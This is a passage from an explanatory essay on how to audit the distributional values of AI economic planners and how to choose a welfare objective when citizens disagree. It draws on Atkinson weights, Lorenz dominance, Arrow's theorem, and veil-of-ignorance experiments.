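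*Measuring economic efficiency using inverse-optimum weights* (Hendren, 2020) calculates the weights for the United States from the cost of small tax cuts. A tax cut worth $1 to the lowest earners costs the government about $1.15, partly because some people change their earnings to qualify for larger tax credits. A tax cut worth $1 to the highest earners costs about $0.65, because lower rates encourage them to report more income, which is then taxed. If the current tax schedule is the best possible, the weights must be proportional to these costs. Otherwise, the government could raise welfare by moving money between the groups. A dollar for the lowest earners then counts about 1.77 times as much as a dollar for the highest earners. All the weights remain positive with elasticities of 0.1 or 0.5 instead of the usual 0.3.

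Weighting the poor 1.77 times as heavily as the rich is a mild preference. If their incomes differed by a factor of ten, that ratio would imply an ε of about 0.25 in the Atkinson formula. The actual gap between the top and bottom of the US income distribution is wider, so the implied ε is even lower, far below the 1.4 in the withdrawn federal guidance.

Better estimates of how people respond to taxes would make such audits more reliable. *Tax-Benefit Revealed Social Preferences in Europe and the US* (2014) compares 17 EU countries and the United States using elasticities estimated from the same data as the incomes. For an AI planner, the auditor should use the elasticity in the planner's own simulation, because the planner bases its tax rates on it.

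### Where the recommendation changes

Once auditors know or have estimated the weights, they can vary them and see whether the recommendation changes. In the five-household economy, the recommendation switches from Policy A to Policy C at an ε of 0.66 under the Atkinson formula, or at a k of about 0.76 if the planner multiplies mean income by (1 − k × Gini). Someone who thinks ε is around 1 can reject Policy A without settling on an exact value, but the choice is close for someone who thinks ε is around 0.6.

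The auditor should vary the forecasts in the same way. Policy A is predicted to raise household 5's income by 53 thousand. With ε at 0.5, it beats Policy C only if the increase is at least 35 thousand. With mean income as the measure, it beats both rivals as long as the increase is more than 18 thousand. The case for Policy A is therefore more sensitive to forecast errors when the planner gives some extra weight to the poor.

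Björkegren and colleagues did this kind of exercise for PROGRESA. They changed the objective and ranked the households again to see who would have had priority.

| What the ranking is based on | Priority for indigenous households | Priority for higher incomes | Missed school days per child | Sick days per child |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actual poverty score | +0.61 | −0.24 | 0.169 | 0.645 |
| Residents' stated values | +2.29 | −0.34 | 0.162 | 0.634 |
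| Equal welfare weights | +1.99 | −0.18 | 0.169 | 0.649 |
| Consumption only | +2.37 | −0.38 | 0.172 | 0.651 |
| Schooling only | −0.11 | +0.30 | 0.146 | 0.641 |
| Health only | −0.02 | +0.18 | 0.172 | 0.600 |

Weighting all households equally would have given indigenous households much higher priority than they had. Valuing only schooling would have favored richer households. Average outcomes differ far less than the priorities do. Average consumption varies by only about 2.5% across the six rankings, so an official who saw only the averages might think the choice of objective hardly mattered.

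Auditors should therefore publish gains and losses by income group as well as the totals. For the five-household economy, in thousands, these are:

| | Household 1 | Household 2 | Household 3 | Household 4 | Household 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy A | −1 | −2 | −2 | +2 | +53 |
| Policy B | −2 | −2 | +10 | +4 | +5 |
| Policy C | +8 | +5 | +1 | −2 | −7 |

In a real country each group contains millions of people, and its average can hide large losses. If half of the poorest fifth gain 3 thousand each and the other half lose 2 thousand, the group's average gain is 0.5 thousand. The published figures should include the share of each group that loses and how much those people lose.

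### What an audit cannot show

Auditing an adviser's recommendations alone can't separate its values from its predictions. An adviser that recommends Policy A may give little weight to the poor, or it may predict that growth will raise their incomes too. The auditor can ask for its forecasts first, then supply the incomes in the table and ask for a new recommendation. If it switches to Policy C, its forecasts were probably the reason for its original advice. If it still recommends Policy A, the more likely reason is that it gives little weight to the poor, although it may have disregarded the table.

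It is often too late to ask the people who made a past decision what they expected. PROGRESA's designers may have expected every household to gain about equally. If so, they meant to favor indigenous households, even though the ranking and the measured gains together imply a lower weight on those households. Their successors could still use the audit to see that the program wasn't doing what its designers wanted.

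An audit also treats any outcome it omits as worthless. Suppose an adviser prefers doing nothing to Policy A because the policy includes a factory that would pollute the air around households 1 and 2. An auditor who counts only income will attribute that choice to an ε above 1.27 instead of to the pollution. The PROGRESA audit has the same limitation, because it assumes that unmeasured effects were zero or of no value to the program. An unmeasured benefit would do little harm if it were equally large for everyone, since the constant a would absorb it, but a benefit that was larger for some households could look like favoritism toward them.

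Finally, choices that fit a set of weights don't prove that the system uses those weights. An adviser that prefers C to A, and A to doing nothing, could have an ε of 1, but Sen's rank weights lead to the same choices. The auditor can test a new case where the two disagree, such as a policy that lowers household 1's income from 10 to 4 thousand and raises household 2's from 20 to 29 thousand. This policy raises welfare under rank weights but lowers it under the Atkinson formula for every ε between 0.66 and 1.27. If the adviser accepts the policy, the auditor can rule out the Atkinson formula with any ε in that range.

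Weights that predict every test case may still fail on other cases. A language model might be repeating arguments from its training data or favoring whichever option comes first, and its choices can change with the role it is given. Auditors should shuffle the options, repeat each question, and use the same instructions that officials use. The results then support a claim about how the system behaves in that setting, which a government needs to know before relying on it.

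### What to disclose

A government that uses an AI planner could publish the results of these tests in a short table. The example table is for a planner that maximizes mean income and recommends Policy A. For an adviser without a formula, the government should replace the weights with the estimated range and add the model's version, its instructions, and how often its recommendation changed when officials repeated the question.

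| What to disclose | Example |
|---|---|
| What counts for each person | Household income; health, leisure and household size don't count |
| Welfare weights | 0.2 for every household |
| Property tests | Passes all three, but a transfer to a poorer household never raises the score |
| Gains and losses | Households 1, 2 and 3 lose 1, 2 and 2 thousand; households 4 and 5 gain 2 and 53 thousand |
| Values that would change the recommendation | Policy C if ε is above 0.66 |
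| Forecasts that would change the recommendation | Policy B if household 5 gains less than 18 thousand |
| Source of the forecasts | The behavioral model, its assumed elasticity and its past errors |

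## Choosing a measure when people disagree

Suppose a government publishes a table like that one and nobody disputes its entries. Household 5 may still want the planner to maximize mean income, while household 1 wants a measure that favors the poor. More disclosure won't resolve this disagreement, because it is about the objective.

Letting the planner's operator choose the measure is the easiest option, but it is risky. Korinek and Balwit explain that the risk remains even if the operator is an altruist who wants only what society wants. If the operator misjudges society's preferences, or those preferences change, "the supposed altruist would become a dictator" unless some democratic process can correct the mistake. A finance ministry that sincerely believes the public wants an ε of 1.3 runs this risk if nobody can make it change the number.

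### Acting only where the measures agree

A planner could start with the comparisons that people don't dispute. Korinek and Balwit call an AI system socially aligned if its choices never contradict the rankings society generally agrees on, even if those rankings leave many options uncompared. For incomes, economists have an exact test, generalized Lorenz dominance, of whether a large family of measures would all rank two income distributions the same way.

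The test ranks households from poorest to richest under each policy and adds up their incomes from the bottom, first for the poorest household, then for the poorest two, and so on. One policy dominates another if its running total is at least as high at every point and higher at at least one.

| Total income in thousands | Poorest 1 | Poorest 2 | Poorest 3 | Poorest 4 | All 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
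| Do nothing | 10 | 30 | 60 | 100 | 200 |
| Policy A | 9 | 27 | 55 | 97 | 250 |
| Policy B | 8 | 26 | 66 | 110 | 215 |
| Policy C | 18 | 43 | 74 | 112 | 205 |

Policy C has a higher total than doing nothing in all five columns, so every measure that rises with income and favors equality ranks C higher. These measures include the Atkinson formula at any ε, Sen's rank weights and the lowest income.

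We can see why by turning the do-nothing incomes into Policy C's incomes in small steps. First, we move 7 thousand from household 5 to household 1, and 2 thousand from household 4 to household 2. Both transfers go from a richer household to a poorer one without reversing any ranks. Then we add 1, 3 and 1 thousand of new income to households 1, 2 and 3. Anyone who accepts the Pigou–Dalton principle and welcomes extra income for anybody must approve of each step.

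When the running totals cross, measures within the family give different rankings. Policy A produces the larger total income across the five households, and Policy C produces the larger income for the poorest household, so A ranks higher by the mean and C ranks higher by maximin. None of A, B and C passes the test against either of the others.

Atkinson proved the original result in 1970 for distributions with the same mean. He used the Lorenz curve, which plots the share of total income that goes to the poorest 10%, 20% and so on. Foster, Majumdar and Mitra (1990) call the result surprising because economists had mostly used the curve to describe inequality, not to make value judgments. In 1983 Anthony Shorrocks extended the test to distributions with different means by replacing shares with amounts of money.

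*Social Welfare Analysis of Income Distributions* (Bellù and Liberati, 2005), a training module for the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization, shows why the change matters with an example of five people who have incomes of 3, 6, 9, 12 and 15. If the third person's income rises to 11, nobody loses, but the poorest two people's share falls from 20% to 19.1%, so a comparison of shares is inconclusive. If instead the richest person's income falls to 13, the share of every poorer group rises although nobody gains. Under the test with amounts, the first change is an improvement and the second is a loss.

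In *Dominance Criteria for Critical-Level Generalized Utilitarianism*, Trannoy and Weymark (2007) suggest interpreting tests of this kind as a way to handle disagreement. Citizens may accept the same general type of formula but disagree about how strongly it should favor the worse-off. The test finds the comparisons on which they would all still agree.

The agreement is narrower than it looks if the population can change, because the test then compares incomes per head. If the poorest household in the example emigrated, the remaining four would dominate the original five, and the test would count this as an improvement. Trannoy and Weymark develop an alternative with a critical level, the income at which adding a person makes society neither better nor worse off. If that level were 5 thousand, the departure of a household with 10 thousand would count as a loss.

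The policy that a planner ends up with if it acts only on agreement also depends on where it starts. If it starts from doing nothing, it would move to Policy C and stop. If Policy A were already in force, the planner would keep it, since no other policy dominates A.

Citizens who disagree about the exact value of ε can still agree on a policy if they agree on a range. Everyone whose ε is above 0.66 ranks Policy C first, so someone at 0.7 and someone at 2 can choose it without settling on a value. But one citizen in a million with an ε of 0.5 would break the unanimity. Korinek and Balwit expect larger groups to agree on less and suggest accepting near-universal agreement, which means somebody has to decide how many dissenters the planner may ignore.

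### Voting on the objective

*Social Environment Design* (2024) proposes a framework in which people vote on the objective and an AI government then looks for policies that achieve it. Voters choose from a fixed menu of welfare functions, whereas the players in the Democratic AI experiment voted on policies they had already tried. The government's own preferences can also count. The paper is a research agenda and reports no experimental results, so we don't know how voters would choose from such a menu.

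People might vote for whichever measure gives them the higher income. Suppose the five households choose between the mean, the median and the lowest income, knowing that these lead to Policies A, B and C respectively. Households 1, 2 and 3 vote for the lowest income over the mean, so it wins by three votes to two. The other two results follow from the earlier votes on policies. The median beats the lowest income, and it ties with the mean because household 2 is indifferent between those two.

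Suppose Policy A gave household 2 an extra $100. The mean would beat the median by three votes to two, and every measure would lose to one of the others. The French mathematician Condorcet described cycles like this in 1785. If the households vote on two measures first and then vote between the winner and the third, the measure introduced last will win, so the official who sets the order can pick the policy.

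In 1950 Kenneth Arrow proved that the problem goes well beyond majority voting. With three or more options, no method of combining individual rankings into a complete and consistent ranking for society can meet all of these conditions:

- It works whatever rankings people have.
- If everyone ranks one option above another, so does society.
- Society's ranking of two options depends only on how people rank those two.
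- No one person's ranking always prevails.

Arrow's theorem applies only to methods that use rankings alone, so it doesn't rule out choosing an objective democratically. The Atkinson formula also uses the size of each person's income, so it can produce a consistent ranking without a dictator, but it requires comparing one person's gain with another's. Arrow wrote in 1951 that adding up different people's utilities "seems to make no sense", though by 1978 he was willing to adopt the utilitarian viewpoint for the purposes of a paper. Korinek and Balwit avoid the theorem by not requiring a complete ranking.

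Cycles also can't arise if citizens disagree only about ε and each prefers values closer to their own. If five citizens want 0, 0.5, 1, 1.3 and 2, then 1 beats any other value in a majority vote. This is a good reason to vote on a single number instead of a list of unrelated measures. But a vote on ε can't lead to Policy B, which three of the five households prefer to Policy C, because no value of ε selects it.

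### Choosing without knowing your position

Households vote for their own incomes because they know which household they are. Rawls asked what principles people would choose behind a "veil of ignorance", without knowing their own place in society. He thought they would protect the worst-off. Harsanyi, who had used a similar idea earlier, thought rational people would instead assume an equal chance of being anyone and maximize their expected utility, which leads to adding up utilities.

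The veil can remove self-interest, but people behind it may still disagree if they feel differently about risk. Someone with an equal chance of being each of the five households expects 50 thousand under Policy A and 41 thousand under Policy C. A person who cares only about expected income picks A, and a person whose utility is the logarithm of income picks C. In the philosopher Lara Buchak's version, people consider their attitudes to risk as well as their chances. According to *Avoiding risks behind the veil of ignorance* (2025), the result is a form of utilitarianism with weights that depend on a person's rank, much like Sen's.

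*Using the Veil of Ignorance to align AI systems* (Weidinger, McKee and colleagues, 2023) reports five online studies with 2,508 participants in total. Each participant joined a group of four that harvested trees, on fields that ranged from sparse to dense, with help from an AI assistant. The participant chose whether the assistant would help the most disadvantaged players or collect as many trees as possible by working on the dense fields. Only some participants knew which field was theirs when they chose.

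The odds ratio in the table is the odds that people behind the veil chose to help the disadvantaged, divided by the odds for people who knew their field. If half of the people who knew their field made that choice, an odds ratio of 2.6 would mean that 72% of those behind the veil did.

| Study | Setup | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Written description of the harvest | 9.3 |
| 2 | The same, with more people | 2.6 |
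| 3 | Participants play the game in real time | 2.2 |
| 4 | Participants know the other players are bots | 4.5 |
| 5 | Labels are just "Principle A" and "Principle B" | No significant effect |

The effect appeared in four of five studies, including two large preregistered ones. It disappeared when bar charts of the harvests replaced the verbal descriptions, so the wording of a ballot could matter as much as the veil.

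The researchers then gave participants a new random field and asked whether they would choose the same principle again. In the second study, 66% of those who had chosen to help the disadvantaged behind the veil said they would do so again when it was now against their interest, compared with 30% of those who had known their field. Among people who had chosen the largest harvest and now had a poor field, only 29% of those who had chosen behind the veil would repeat the choice, as would 33% of those who had known their field. The extra round was hypothetical, though, so participants gave up nothing by keeping the same principle.

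Weidinger and colleagues conclude that the veil works mainly by making people think about fairness. In the first study, mentions of fairness accounted for 51% of the variation in choices behind the veil, and attitudes to risk for 6.5%. But participants explained their choices afterward, and someone who has just helped the disadvantaged will naturally mention fairness. *Economics of the community mechanism* describes an experiment by Kameda and others that suggests a larger role for attitudes to risk, because people's choices about dividing money between strangers closely matched the gambles they chose for themselves.

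The experiment also offered only two principles. In an older experiment by Norman Frohlich and Joe Oppenheimer, groups of five students had to agree on one of four principles before learning which income class they would be in. Most groups chose a compromise that maximized average income while guaranteeing a minimum. *Normative Common Ground Replication (NormCoRe)* (Deck, Allmendinger and colleagues, 2026) reran this experiment with groups of AI agents.

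| Number of groups that chose | Students | AI agents, main test | AI agents, Chinese models | AI agents, US models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest minimum | 1 | 0 | 14 | 4 |
| Highest average | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| Highest average with a minimum | 23 | 29 | 15 | 21 |
| Highest average with a limit on inequality | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| No agreement | 7 | 3 | 4 | 6 |

In the main test, the AI groups made the students' favorite choice even more often than the students did. But the result depended on the model and the language. With Spanish-speaking agents, 15 of 34 groups failed to agree, compared with 4 of 34 in English. A government that used AI agents instead of asking citizens could get a different result by changing the language of the prompt.

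The students' compromise would also leave the designers to set the minimum. As with the income floors discussed earlier, changing it by 1 thousand can change whether Policy A or Policy C is chosen.

### Giving weight to several measures

A vote on the objective leaves the losing side with nothing, even with 49% of the votes. A planner could instead give everybody's views some weight. The economist Charles Manski argues in *What is the general Welfare?* that social welfare functions should express people's actual, varied preferences, including their views about distribution, because the functions economists use are often far from those preferences.

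Manski acknowledges that some people prefer more inequality or favor discrimination. If a policy raises the utility of one member of a disliked group by 3, but four neighbors each lose 1 out of spite, total utility falls. A utilitarian planner would therefore reject the policy. The economist Marc Fleurbaey, whom Manski quotes, explains that the usual practice of counting only self-centered preferences keeps benevolent and malevolent feelings from affecting who gets what. Designers who follow Manski would have to count spiteful preferences or decide which preferences to exclude, and excluding any is itself a value judgment.

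Manski also stresses that the rule for combining preferences embodies a view of equity. He quotes Arrow, who ends his review of Rawls by doubting that any rule can be "completely acceptable to all".

Another approach is to score each policy on every rival measure and average the scores, perhaps weighting each measure by the share of citizens who support it. A game in *Social Environment Design* uses an objective of this kind, combining the players' total with the lowest result. The difficulty is putting the measures on a common scale. If a planner in the five-household economy puts a weight of 60% on the lowest income and 40% on the mean, Policy C wins with 27.2 against 25.4 for Policy A. If the planner uses total income instead of the mean, Policy A wins by 105.4 to 92.8. With a fixed population, the mean and the total always rank policies the same way, but the total here is five times as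 large, so the lowest income has much less influence on the combined score.

Designers could rescale each measure so that the worst available policy scores 0 and the best scores 1. The last column of the table shows the effect of adding a Policy D, with incomes of 0, 20, 30, 45 and 115 thousand.

| | Mean | Median | Lowest | Average score | Average score with D on the list |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
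| Do nothing | 0 | 0.17 | 0.20 | 0.12 | 0.24 |
| Policy A | 1 | 0 | 0.10 | 0.37 | 0.50 |
| Policy B | 0.30 | 1 | 0 | 0.43 | 0.58 |
| Policy C | 0.10 | 0.25 | 1 | 0.45 | 0.45 |

Policy D scores only 0.12 and cannot win, but adding it moves Policy C from first place to third. Policy D leaves the poorest household with nothing, which stretches the scale for the lowest income and shrinks the gap between 8 and 18 thousand on that scale. This change in ranking breaks Arrow's third condition, and an official who wanted Policy B could exploit it by adding a proposal that cannot win.

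A scale that doesn't depend on the list of policies avoids this. The equally distributed equivalent is always an amount of money, so a planner can average it over several values of ε. With equal weight on 0, 0.5, 1 and 2, Policy C scores 35.8 thousand and Policy A scores 35.5 thousand, whatever other policies anyone proposes. But measures that vary more between policies still have more influence on the average. If Policy A gave household 5 another 10 thousand, it would overtake Policy C, and more than half of its improvement would come from the plain mean (ε = 0). Citizens who support a high ε could fairly complain that their view had less influence than the equal weights suggested.

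### Leaving the choice to elected bodies

A planner that only prepares options doesn't need a single objective. It could find the best policy under each of several measures, show who gains and loses, and let a legislature choose.

The closest example is a version of the AI Economist that models the pandemic in the United States. In it, a federal government pays subsidies and 51 state-level governments choose how strict their restrictions are. *Building a Foundation for Data-Driven, Interpretable, and Robust Policy Design* (2021) analyzes this model under several definitions of social welfare. In simulation, with the calibrated weights, the AI policies raised federal welfare by 4.7% compared with the real policies and paid very little in subsidies. Welfare improved for 33 of the 51 state-level governments. When the researchers quadrupled the federal government's priority on health, it paid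 very large subsidies, which led the states to tighten their restrictions.

A legislature could learn from this that the case for large subsidies depends on how much it values health. It should pay less attention to the AI's improvement over real policies, because the AI was trying to maximize the researchers' scoring formula and real officials weren't.

Kasy would go further than a vote in a national legislature. He wants democratic control at many levels of society over what algorithms maximize, especially by the people their decisions affect. Job seekers, for example, would have a say in the objective of an algorithm that matches them to jobs. Kasy doesn't expect companies to choose socially good objectives voluntarily, because they exist to make profits, so he looks to unions, journalists, courts and regulators to pressure them. Citizens would also need some control over data and computing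 power, because otherwise they would have to trust whoever runs the system to pursue the objective they chose.

Majorities can still neglect minorities at each of these levels. For example, homeless people are a small minority in any town that votes on who gets a place in a shelter. Korinek and Balwit describe rights as a common way for societies to record what they agree on while leaving the rest open. A right to an income of at least 10 thousand would rule out Policies A and B, whatever the majority wanted. Such rights work best if people agree on them before they know which policies the rights will block.

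Whoever draws up the options also keeps considerable power. If a ministry shows the five households only Policies B and C, B wins, but if it shows them only A and C, C wins. A planner can search thousands of policies, while legislators will read descriptions of perhaps three. As a safeguard, opposition parties and outside groups could submit their own measures, and the planner could report the best policy under each. This would require little more than computing time, though most groups would need help turning their views into a formula.

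All of this takes time, and a finance ministry in a recession can't wait for years. UN members were still negotiating over a headline number in November 2026. In the five-household economy, each year of debate without a policy leaves household 1 with 8 thousand less than it would have under Policy C.

The dominance test offers a partial remedy. Since every measure in its family ranks Policy C above doing nothing, the government could adopt C at once and continue the debate from there. Households 4 and 5 would object even though the measures agree, because they would lose 2 and 7 thousand. Unless a right to a minimum income prevented it, Households 3, 4 and 5 could also vote later to replace C with Policy B, which would cost the two poorest households 10 and 7 thousand.
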